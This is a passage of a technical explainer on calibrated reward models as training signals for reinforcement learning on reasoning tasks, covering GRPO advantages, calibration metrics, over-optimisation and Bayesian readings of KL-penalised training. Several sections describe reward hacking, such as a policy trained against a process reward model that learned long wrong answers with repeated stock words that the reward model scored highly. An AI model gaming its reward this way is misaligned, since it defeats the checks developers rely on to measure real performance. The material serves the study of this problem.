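# Calibrated reward models as oversight signals for reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks

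## Background: reward models, calibration and over-optimisation

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scoring procedure gives it a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use this method to teach large language models to reason, mostly on mathematics and programming problems, where a short program can compare the final answer with a known solution. Where no such program exists, a second neural network, called the reward model, supplies the reward.

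A reward model is calibrated when its scores match the probability that an answer is correct, so about 80% of the answers it scores 0.8 are correct. Calibration may not make a reward model safe to train against, because training shifts the answers towards whatever raises the score, and that can mean towards incorrect answers that the reward model scores too highly.

### One round of training

Researchers call the language model in training the policy, meaning a rule that gives every possible response to a prompt some probability. A verifier is anything that judges whether a response is correct: an answer checker, a test suite or a reward model. One round goes like this:

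1. The training program draws a prompt, say a competition problem.
2. The policy writes several responses to it, sampled at random so that they differ. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm that most of this literature uses, took 64 per question. Small experiments often take eight.
3. The verifier gives each response a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.
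4. The algorithm turns the rewards into advantages, which are positive for responses that beat the others in their group and negative for the rest.
5. An update to the policy's parameters makes every token (word fragment) of a positive-advantage response more probable, and every token of a negative-advantage response less probable.

The next round starts from the changed policy, so the verifier always evaluates responses from the current policy. Measurements on those responses are called on-policy.

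The algorithm is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that GRPO uses the group's mean reward as the baseline, whereas older methods trained a separate network, typically as large as the policy, to estimate it. If two of eight responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each incorrect one gets −0.58.

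Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, objected to the division. It gives extra weight to questions with a small spread of rewards, which are the very easy and the very hard ones. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, uses only

$$A_i = r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G),$$

and also drops a division by response length, which had favoured long wrong answers. The correct and incorrect responses in the example now get +0.75 and −0.25. To see the difference in weighting, add up the absolute advantages in a group. A question with one correct response in eight then counts for 66% as much as an evenly split question under GRPO, and for 44% as much under Dr. GRPO.

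Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences between a learned reward model's scores. If eight responses score between 0.50 and 0.52, GRPO gives them advantages as large as if their scores had been spread from 0 to 1. More generally, replacing every score $r$ in a group by $ar+b$, with $a>0$, leaves the GRPO advantages unchanged. Dr. GRPO's advantages don't depend on $b$, but they are multiplied by $a$. So neither algorithm is affected if a reward model is badly calibrated because it scores every answer 0.2 too high.

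Many training runs also include a KL penalty, a term that penalises the policy for moving away from its starting distribution. Liu and colleagues say the usual reason is to keep the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate. They left the penalty out because they used a rule-based verifier, which doesn't lose accuracy when the policy moves.

### Where answer keys run out

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, sort verifiers by what they compare a response with. Answer checkers extract the final answer and test whether it matches a reference. Execution-based checkers run the response, for instance a program against its unit tests. Model-based verifiers are language models that judge the response. Developers have often preferred rule-based verifiers where they had the choice. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used them for mathematics, code and logic, and avoided learned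 reward models because these had proved susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training, where a policy raises its reward through errors in the verifier while its true performance falls.

A correct final answer is weak evidence that the argument behind it is sound. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model can reach the right number through flawed logic or lucky errors, and that proving a theorem often produces no number to check. A proof assistant such as Lean can check a proof if someone has first translated the problem correctly into its formal language. For proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, Shao and colleagues had experts grade sample proofs 0, 0.5 or 1 and trained a language model to predict the grades. They then used the predicted grade as the reward for a proof-writing model, which scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition with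 a large amount of computation per problem. For essays, advice or research questions, it is less clear what counts as a correct answer. Developers of models for these tasks write rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. A language-model judge scores each criterion, and a formula combines the scores. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) surveys such rewards in domains with no checkable signal, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that they depend strongly on the quality of the judge.

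Learned rewards are attractive even where an answer key exists. When all responses in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that after one pass of training, every sampled response from a model with 1.5 billion parameters still failed on 39.9% of the competition problems in the MATH dataset and 78.2% of a harder set. A process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, can still give promising failed responses higher scores than hopeless ones.

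The runs in *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model trained on labels generated by a rule. *DeepSeekMath* notes that existing algorithms treat the reward signal as fully reliable, although about 20% of labels are wrong even in carefully annotated data, and it lists reward model uncertainty as an open problem. A calibrated score is one way to express that uncertainty.

### Measuring calibration

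Write $c$ for the correctness of a response (0 or 1) and $r$ for its score. On a stated set of responses, a reward model is calibrated if, for every score $s$ that occurs,

$$P(c = 1 \mid r = s) = s.$$

Calibration is defined on a stated set because the same reward model can be calibrated on school problems and give scores that are far too high on olympiad problems. Here are ten answers with scores from three invented reward models.

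| Answer | Correct? | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | yes | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | yes | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 4 | yes | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 5 | no | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 6 | yes | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 7 | yes | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 8 | no | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 9 | no | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 10 | no | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Calibration error (ECE) | | 0 | 0 | 0.34 |
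| Brier score | | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| AUC | | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between mean score and accuracy across groups of answers with similar scores, weighted by group size. Model C gives 0.9 to six answers, all correct, and 0.7 to four answers, all wrong. Its gaps are 0.1 and 0.7, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.34. Model A has an ECE of 0, because four of the five answers it scores at 0.8 are correct, as are two of the five it scores at 0.4.

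The Brier score is the mean of $(r-c)^2$, so lower is better. It depends on both calibration and informativeness, so A and C can tie at 0.20 for opposite reasons. A calibrated model usually still scores above zero. A's 0.20 comes entirely from giving good and bad answers the same score. The answers at 0.8, one of which is bad, contribute 0.08, and those at 0.4, some of which are good, contribute 0.12.

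AUC (or AUROC) is the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random incorrect one, with ties counting half. The table holds 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Model A puts 12 in the right order, ties 10 and reverses 2, so its AUC is (12 + 10/2)/24 = 17/24, or 0.71. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not their values.

Model B gives every answer 0.6, the average accuracy of the set, so its calibration error is zero even though its scores don't help tell correct answers from wrong ones. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) warn about this flaw in the metric in *Know What You Don't Know*. Model B is useless as a reward because every response in a group gets the same score, which makes every advantage zero. Model C has by far the worst calibration error but would be an ideal reward here. It gives correct answers 0.9 and wrong answers 0.7,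 and if the ten answers formed one group, GRPO would normalise these scores to the same advantages as the answer key's 1 and 0.

Among real confidence scores, one can also be better calibrated than another but worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, though the contrast is less clear-cut. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) compared several measures of a language model's confidence in its answers to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from multiple documents. The average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUC of 0.72 and a calibration error of 0.36. A linear classifier on the model's internal activations had a much lower calibration error, 0.10, but its AUC was only 0.55, barely better than guessing.

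Training a verifier to be accurate doesn't automatically calibrate it. If a proof has a 70% chance of being right, reporting 0.7 minimises the expected Brier score. Shao and colleagues instead rewarded their proof verifier with $1-|s'-s|$ for predicting grade $s'$ when the experts gave $s$. If the grade is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is $0.3+0.4s'$, which is highest at $s'=1$. This reward therefore favours predicting the likelier grade over reporting its probability.

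Developers can repair calibration after training. The standard cheap method is a Platt fit, named after John Platt. It needs a set of answers of known correctness and the reward model's raw score $s$ for each of them, and it passes the raw scores through an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}.$$

An optimiser picks $a$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy, $-c\log p-(1-c)\log(1-p)$, averaged over the labelled answers. $a$ stretches or compresses the confidence, and $b$ shifts it. The fit doesn't change the network, and as long as $a$ is positive it doesn't change the order of the answers, so AUC stays the same. In the table above, the fit would push C's 0.9 towards 1 and its 0.7 towards 0, but it could not improve B. Park and colleagues found that temperature scaling, an even simpler correction, was inadequate for process reward models, which often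 overestimate the chance of success, so they retrained the output layer instead.

A Platt fit forces the average of $p$ to equal the average accuracy on the fitting set. It makes $p$ correct at each score only if accuracy rises with the raw score along a logistic curve.

### Three meanings of "zero-mean error"

Papers on noisy rewards often assume that a reward model's errors average to zero. This can mean at least three things, and arguments fail when a property proved for one meaning is assumed to hold for another. Let the error be $e=r-c$.

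A reward model's error can be zero on average over a set of responses, meaning that its overestimates and underestimates cancel out. This is a weak property. If we swap model A's two scores, so that answers 1 to 5 get 0.4 and answers 6 to 10 get 0.8, the average score still equals the average accuracy of 0.6, but the model now gives the worse half of the answers the higher score.

A reward model is calibrated if its errors average zero among responses with the same score. In model A, answers 1 to 4 each have an error of −0.2 and answer 5 has an error of +0.8, so the errors sum to zero. But answer 5 is still wrong, and it gets a reward of 0.8 every time the policy writes it.

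A random score is unbiased for each response if its average over repeated scoring of that response equals the response's true correctness, so that the error averages to zero. For example, a checker might give the wrong verdict at random 10% of the time on any response. Scoring "accept" as 1.125 and "reject" as −0.125 corrects for these errors. A correct response then scores 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1 on average, and an incorrect one scores 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.

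A deterministic score can be unbiased for each response only if it is perfect. An unbiased score must average 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, and a deterministic score always equals its average. Most trained reward models are deterministic, or close to it, so when one misscores an incorrect response, it makes roughly the same error each time that response is sampled.

Even a randomised reward can't be both calibrated and unbiased for each response unless it is perfect. A calibrated score is a probability, so it lies between 0 and 1, and a score in that range can average exactly 0 or 1 only if it always equals that value. The corrected checker above is unbiased only because it gives rewards outside this range. The effect of calibration on the training gradient is therefore a separate question.

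The discussion so far treats the correctness of a finished response as a settled fact. As Damani and colleagues also note, its objective probability of being correct is 0 or 1, and any remaining uncertainty is the judge's. An unfinished solution can have a probability in between. If the policy reaches a correct answer in 60% of its attempts to continue from the same first three steps, the right score for those steps is 0.6.

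### Over-optimisation

The standard demonstration of reward model over-optimisation, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023), predates reasoning models. Measuring true quality is expensive when it requires human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had it label pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. When they optimised policies against the proxies, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Over-optimisation is training past the point where true performance peaks or stalls.

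They measured how far the policy had moved by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between its current and starting distributions. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depending on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores and less over-optimisation. A KL penalty stopped the policy earlier but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, although Gao and colleagues suspected that this result was sensitive to their settings.

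The proxies were miscalibrated because each label recorded only which response the gold model scored higher, not by how much. Gao and colleagues therefore rescaled the proxy scores to minimise cross-entropy on held-out labels, a method similar to the Platt fit. They did this after the experiments, and note that it doesn't affect best-of-$n$ sampling, where one draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score, because multiplying all scores by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest. Best-of-$n$ showed the same rise and fall as reinforcement learning, so this kind of correction couldn't have prevented it.

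They also worked out what plain noise would do. If the proxy score is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero, then responses with proxy score $\hat{x}$ have an average true reward of

$$\hat{x}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

A calibrated proxy would output this shrunken value. It is lower than $\hat{x}$ but always increases with $\hat{x}$, so under this model harder optimisation never lowers the expected gold score. The gold scores did fall, so the proxies' errors must have had some other structure.

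Agrawal and colleagues recently trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on reasoning tasks with GRPO and no KL penalty, using either an answer checker or a process reward model as the reward. They multiplied the process reward model's step scores to get a single reward. At 1.5 billion parameters, the policy trained with the checker solved 71.11% of GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, while the one trained with the process reward model solved 31.16%. On 500 harder problems from MATH, the figures were 39.80% and 14.20%. The wrong answers that the process reward model scored highly were long, with many steps and repeated stock words.

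These are two separately trained models, so the 40-point gap isn't one model's decline over time. The gap also depends on the setup. At 7 billion parameters it nearly disappeared, at 92.33% against 92.00%. With a different and weaker process reward model, the same recipe reached 36.20% on the MATH problems. When training used only the MATH problems on which the checker had rejected every sampled response, the checker's reward was nearly always zero, and the process reward model, though flawed, was evidently the better signal, scoring 64.52% against 49.43% on GSM8K.

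Agrawal and colleagues trained a policy against a process reward model, which gave the policy's responses an average score of 0.51, although only 1.7% were correct. Its calibration error on those responses was therefore at least 0.49. A second process reward model, not used in the training, gave the same responses an average score of 0.03. The first reward model had not been recalibrated, and its scores matched correctness poorly on difficult problems even before this training. The result shows that an uncalibrated reward model can fail badly, but not whether a calibrated one would have avoided this failure or would also have failed because the policy learned to trigger its errors.

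### Calibrated rewards and calibrated policies

"Calibration" has a second use in the same literature. It often refers to the policy: a model that answers a question and adds that it is 70% sure should be right in 70% of such cases. Damani and colleagues train for this by asking for a confidence $q$ along with each answer and paying

$$c - (q-c)^2.$$

If the answer is correct with probability $p$, the policy maximises its expected reward by stating confidence $q=p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. This increases with $p$, so the policy gains from being accurate as well as calibrated. On HotpotQA, calibration error fell from 0.37 under ordinary training to 0.03, while accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.1%.

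Training with a calibrated reward can still produce a poorly calibrated policy. An exact answer key is a perfectly calibrated reward, since it gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to the others, yet training with answer-checking rewards tends to make policies overconfident. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that the average confidence of an 8-billion-parameter model rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during GRPO training, while its overconfidence on competition problems grew. A calibrated policy also doesn't replace a missing verifier. The $c$ in Damani and colleagues' formula came from an answer key, and a task without one would need another source for it.

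## The case for calibrated rewards

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) want a reward that works without an answer key. They think learned rewards have struggled in this role because their scores aren't probabilities. They argue that calibrated scores are comparable across prompts, can reflect uncertainty where other reward models make confident errors, and turn KL-penalised training into a principled Bayesian update. Decision theory also supports calibration, because calibrated scores contain no systematic overestimate for training to exploit.

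### Comparable scores and middling scores

Developers train many reward models on pairs of responses to the same prompt. The usual Bradley–Terry model converts a difference in scores into the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

A reward model trained on pairwise comparisons uses the difference between two answers' scores to predict the probability that one is preferred. Adding 5 to every score on one prompt changes none of these probabilities, so the training data can't determine the overall level of the scores for that prompt. A score of 3 on a geometry problem may therefore mean something different from a score of 3 on an algebra problem. If a reward model is calibrated on both kinds of problem, a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being correct on either.

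Scoring every response in a group too high or too low by the same amount does no harm, but the size of the gaps between scores can matter. Suppose that on one prompt half the responses score 0.9 and half 0.1, and on another half score 0.52 and half 0.48. Dr. GRPO gives advantages of ±0.40 on the first prompt and ±0.02 on the second, so responses carry 20 times as much weight in the policy update on the prompt where the reward model separates good responses from bad. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which makes the advantages ±1 on both prompts. Agnihotri and Kapoor use the Dr. GRPO form to preserve the difference. A KL penalty also requires rewards to be on the same scale across prompts, because a single penalty weight sets how much extra reward justifies a given change in the policy on every prompt.

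Intermediate scores matter most when the reward model can barely separate the responses. If it could output only 0 or 1, it would round 0.52 up and 0.48 down, giving advantages of ±0.5 even though the two responses are almost equally likely to be correct. With calibrated scores, the policy would hardly move. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025), which builds reward models for programming agents, warns of the opposite case, where only 60% of the responses that score 0.9 are correct. It attributes unstable training to such scores, and also argues mathematically that calibration keeps systematic bias out of the training gradient.

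### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that when someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, that option is on average worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. This is because an option whose value happens to be overestimated is more likely to be picked.

The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets it out. Let $V_i$ be the estimate for option $i$ and $\mu_i$ its true value. Call the chosen option $i^*$ and the truly best option $b$. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so $V_{i^*} \ge V_b$. It can't be better than the best option, so $\mu_{i^*} \le \mu_b$. Subtracting gives

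$$V_{i^*}-\mu_{i^*} \;\ge\; V_b-\mu_b.$$

The right side averages zero because the estimate of $b$ is unbiased and the identity of $b$ doesn't depend on the estimates. The left side therefore averages at least zero.

The overestimate depends on the number of options. If all options are equally good and the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the overestimate averages 0.85 for three options and 1.54 for ten. It shrinks if the errors are positively correlated. For example, if a reward model interprets a problem incorrectly and so overrates every response to it by the same amount, the ranking of the responses doesn't change.

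Suppose the true qualities of eight responses to one prompt are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and each estimate adds independent noise with the same distribution. The estimates then have variance 2 and standard deviation 1.41. The highest of eight independent standard normal draws averages 1.42, so the highest estimate averages 1.41 × 1.42, or about 2.01.

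Only half of the variance in the estimates comes from real differences in quality, so by the shrinkage formula that Gao and colleagues used, responses with an estimate of $V$ have an average quality of $V/2$. The chosen response therefore has an average quality of about 1.01, half its average estimate. If we halve every estimate, the chosen response's quality still averages about 1.01, and its estimate now does too, so the overestimate is gone. The halved estimates are calibrated, meaning that responses with a given score have that average quality.

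Halving the estimates doesn't change their order, though, so calibration corrected the forecast but led to the same choice. A perfect judge's choices would have had an average quality of 1.42, and raising the average from 1.01 to that level takes better information about the responses.

The example also shows why advocates ask for calibration rather than for scores that are unbiased for each response. The raw estimates are unbiased, since if we scored a response of quality 2 many times with fresh noise, they would average 2. The halved estimates, which are calibrated, would average 1. But when we select the response with the highest estimate, its raw estimate is too high on average, while its calibrated estimate is still right on average. A comment on the forum post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Smith and Winkler's explanation that the raw estimates are right on average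 given the true values, whereas the calibrated ones are right on average given the estimates. When we choose, we know only the estimates.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the winner's curse in a similar setting. They had language models rewrite their own instructions and kept each rewrite that scored higher than the current version on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on questions the loop had never used. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

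Hu and Tang also tested a calibrated acceptance rule, which shrinks each measured gain towards the typical gain in a pilot run and accepts a rewrite only if the corrected gain is still positive. In theory this can change decisions, because if most rewrites do harm, a small measured gain is probably luck and the loop should reject it. Over whole runs, however, the rule did no better than keeping whatever scored higher. They suggest this may be because the loops reused the same questions, so the current instruction's own inflated score may already have been too high for weak rewrites to beat. These were selection loops, not reinforcement learning, but in them correcting a large overestimate didn't lead to better choices.

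### When the noise differs between answers

Calibration can change which response is chosen when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose true quality has the same distribution as before, and one response has an estimate of 2 with a noise variance of 1, while another has an estimate of 2.5 with a noise variance of 4. The shrinkage factors are $1/(1+1)=1/2$ and $1/(1+4)=1/5$, so the expected qualities are 1 and 0.5. Calibration therefore changes the choice from the second response to the first, which is twice as good in expectation.

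A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with more options. Nine boxes hold 45 gold coins each, but their labels are very noisy, and the highest is 60. A tenth box has an accurate label of 50. Choosing the box with the highest label yields 45 coins, while discounting the noisy labels yields 50.

A reward model's estimate might be noisy for a forty-step proof in an unfamiliar notation and much less noisy for a short calculation. Calibration doesn't guarantee that the model can identify its poor estimates, which it must do to discount the proof properly. Suppose half of all responses have a noise variance of 1 and half a variance of 4, and the reward model can't distinguish the two groups. The calibrated score for a raw estimate of 2 is then 0.68, and for 2.5 it is 0.79. These scores are right on average but, as with a Platt fit, they rank the responses in the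 same order as the raw estimates. To make the better choice, we need a score that is calibrated and also uses information about where the reward model is unreliable.

### Selection by score alone

The strongest theoretical result in favour of calibrated rewards concerns policies that differ from the starting policy only in how much they favour each score. Fix one prompt. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting policy writes response $y$, and let $r(y)$ be the response's score and $c(y)$ its correctness. Assume that the reward model is calibrated on the starting policy's responses to this prompt. The new policy multiplies each probability by a weight that depends only on the score:

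$$\pi(y)=\pi_0(y)\,w(r(y)).$$

Two responses with the same score get the same weight. The mix of correct and incorrect responses at each score therefore stays as it was, and a fraction $s$ of the responses with score $s$ are still correct. Averaging over all scores gives

$$E_{\pi}[c]=E_{\pi_0}[w(r)\,c]=E_{\pi_0}[w(r)\,r]=E_{\pi}[r].$$

The middle step replaces $c$ with its average among responses with the same score, which calibration makes equal to $r$. So the new policy's expected reward equals its true accuracy, however strongly that policy favours high scores.

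Best-of-$n$ sampling is selection of this kind. With ties broken at random, a response's chance of winning depends on its score and on nothing else about it. The exact optimum of KL-penalised training is another case. With penalty weight $\beta$, the training objective is $E_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$. A short proof in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) rewrites it as

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),\qquad \pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

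where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Only the second term depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Its weights, $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, depend only on the score.

Loosening the penalty means lowering $\beta$, or raising $\lambda=1/\beta$. Differentiating the expected reward under $\pi^*$ gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}E_{\pi^*}[r]=E_{\pi^*}[r^2]-\left(E_{\pi^*}[r]\right)^2=\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(r)\ge 0.$$

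Expected reward equals accuracy here, so accuracy never falls as the penalty weakens. It rises as long as the policy produces responses with different scores, and it approaches the highest score among the starting policy's responses.

Suppose the scores are calibrated, and half of the starting policy's responses score 0.9 and half score 0.1. In every row of the table, the average score equals the accuracy.

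| Policy | Responses with score 0.9 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting policy | 50% | 0.50 |
| KL optimum, $\beta=1$ | 69% | 0.65 |
| KL optimum, $\beta=0.5$ | 83% | 0.77 |
| KL optimum, $\beta=0.1$ | almost 100% | 0.90 |
| Best of 2 | 75% | 0.70 |
| Best of 4 | 94% | 0.85 |
| Best of 8 | almost 100% | 0.90 |

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that without calibration, true reward can follow only four patterns as selection gets stronger under best-of-$n$ and similar methods. It can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. With calibrated scores, true reward rises steadily until no higher scores are left to favour.

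The rise in accuracy doesn't require full calibration. If the true accuracy at score $s$ is $m(s)$ rather than $s$, the derivative of accuracy becomes the covariance of $m(r)$ and $r$, which can't be negative as long as $m$ never decreases. Even a reward model that is always overconfident can meet this condition. Calibration also makes the policy's average reward equal its accuracy, so a developer could measure accuracy without an answer key.

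The result also helps interpret Gao and colleagues' experiments. Best-of-$n$ selects responses only by their proxy scores, yet the gold score eventually fell. On at least some prompts, then, the responses with the highest proxy scores must have been worse on average than those with slightly lower scores. A score calibrated within each prompt would have ranked those top responses lower, and best-of-$n$ would not have got worse. This is probably the best argument for calibrated rewards, although calibration within each prompt requires much more than a Platt fit can provide.

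### KL-penalised training as a Bayesian update

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, without a KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Even a perfect reward would have this effect, and the policy would lose the variety of the original model. The KL penalty prevents this collapse, and they explain why using Bayes' rule. The starting policy is the prior, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence about each response, and the optimal policy $\pi^*$ is the posterior.

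In general, $e^{r/\beta}$ is evidence only in a loose sense, since a reward can be any number. But suppose the reward is the logarithm of a probability, $r(y)=\log p(y)$, and $\beta=1$. Then the exponential undoes the logarithm:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,p(y')}.$$

This is Bayes' rule for the probability of a response given that it is correct, where $p(y)$ is the chance that response $y$ is correct. Korbak and colleagues used the same algebra, with inoffensive text as their example. The update is right only if $p(y)$ is a real probability, so $p$ must be calibrated.

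In the example with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the two halves get weights in the ratio 9 to 1. After training, 90% of responses come from the higher-scoring half, and accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Conditioning on correctness doesn't give an accuracy of 1 here because some incorrect responses have the same calibrated score, 0.9, as correct ones, so the update treats them alike. With an answer key, the accuracy would be 1, because incorrect responses would have $p=0$ and disappear. The trained policy's responses do have the same mix of scores as the starting policy's correct responses, with 90% scoring 0.9 in both cases.

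For any calibrated score within a prompt, the new accuracy is

$$\frac{E_{\pi_0}[p^2]}{E_{\pi_0}[p]}=E_{\pi_0}[p]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0}(p)}{E_{\pi_0}[p]}.$$

The gain in accuracy is the variance of the scores divided by their mean. If the ten answers in the earlier table of invented reward models were equally likely responses to one prompt, Model A, with scores of 0.8 and 0.4, would raise accuracy from 0.60 to 0.67. Model B, which scores every answer 0.6, would leave accuracy unchanged.

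The policy is Bayesian only when the penalty weight $\beta$ is 1. At $\beta=0.5$, the weights are $p^2$, as if two independent checks had approved the response, although there was only one. Accuracy in the example would rise to 0.89, above that of the Bayesian policy, but the Bayesian policy departs from the original policy only as far as the evidence warrants and keeps more of its variety.

Agnihotri and Kapoor cite this Bayesian reading as a motive, but they use the calibrated probability itself as the reward, not its logarithm, with a penalty weight of 0.001. The exact optimum for that objective would favour a response with score 0.9 over one with score 0.1 by a factor of $e^{800}$, which is nothing like a single Bayesian update. The result on selection by score alone would still apply to that optimum.

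Korbak and colleagues see the main benefit of their account as separating the choice of a target distribution from the task of getting the policy to match it. A calibrated reward helps with the choice of target. Their analysis takes the reward model as given, though they acknowledge that a policy can learn to exploit weaknesses in real reward models.

### What these results assume

A reward model has to be calibrated within each prompt. Calibration is usually measured on responses pooled from many prompts, and a model can be calibrated on the pooled data while misranking the responses to every prompt. For example, an easy and a hard prompt might be equally common, with the responses to each split evenly between two scores. On the easy prompt, responses scored 0.9 are correct 90% of the time, and those scored 0.5 are always correct. On the hard prompt, responses scored 0.5 are always wrong,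 and those scored 0.1 are correct 10% of the time. Each score matches the pooled accuracy of the responses that received it, but on both prompts the lower-scored responses are correct more often.

| Prompt | Score | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 0.8 | 80% |
| Easy | 0.5 | 100% |
| Hard | 0.5 | 0% |
| Hard | 0.2 | 20% |

Across both prompts, half of the responses with score 0.5 are correct, so the pooled calibration error is zero. But if a policy learns to write only the higher-scoring responses, its accuracy falls from 90% to 80% on the easy prompt and from 10% to 0% on the hard one, even though its average score rises from 0.50 to 0.65.

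Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found a related failure outside language models. They simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment rule could beat random placement. The standard method, which uses model predictions both to choose placements and to evaluate them, still reported employment gains of about 60%. They also proved that such false gains can appear even when the model is accurate and well calibrated on past data, because the new decisions put weight on cases where its errors are larger.

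Calibration also has to hold at every score, including rare ones. Suppose nearly all responses to a prompt score 0.5, and half of those are correct, but one response in a million scores 1.0 and is wrong. The calibration error is one in a million. At $\beta=1$ the exact KL optimum barely changes that response's probability. At $\beta=0.02$ its weight relative to the others grows by a factor of $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion, and the optimal policy produces that wrong response almost every time. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted their calibration on 1,024 labelled responses, a sample that would almost certainly miss a response this rare.

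For the reward model to stay calibrated, training must change the probability of each response based only on its score. Best-of-$n$ satisfies this exactly, but an update to a neural network also affects responses that resemble the ones it reinforces. Suppose 100 equally likely responses score 0.9, and 90 of them are correct. If the ten wrong ones share a style that training encourages, and each becomes five times as likely relative to the correct ones, only 64% of the policy's responses at that score are now correct. The reward model hasn't changed, but it is no longer calibrated on the policy's responses.

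Finally, the Bayesian reading describes the policy only at convergence, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out. The paper adds that explicit KL penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping early. Agnihotri and Kapoor used a penalty weight of 0.001 and stopped after 100 updates, so the early stop presumably kept their policy near its starting point. The theorem doesn't cover policies partway to the optimum.

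## The case that ranking and spread matter more than calibration

Critics of calibration as a goal point out that the policy update depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. They argue that a good reward model scores correct responses above incorrect ones by a wide enough margin for the policy to learn, and that it matters much less whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being correct.

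### What a group-relative update ignores

GRPO's advantages stay the same if every score $r$ in a group becomes $ar+b$, with $a>0$, because subtracting the group mean removes $b$ and dividing by the standard deviation removes $a$. GRPO normalizes each group separately, so $a$ and $b$ can differ from prompt to prompt. As an extreme example, suppose algebra and geometry prompts are equally common, and the policy gets 90% of its algebra answers right but only 10% of its geometry answers.

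| | Model D | Model E |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algebra, correct answers | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Algebra, wrong answers | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Geometry, correct answers | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Geometry, wrong answers | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Calibration error (ECE) | 0.73 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.19 | 0.90 |
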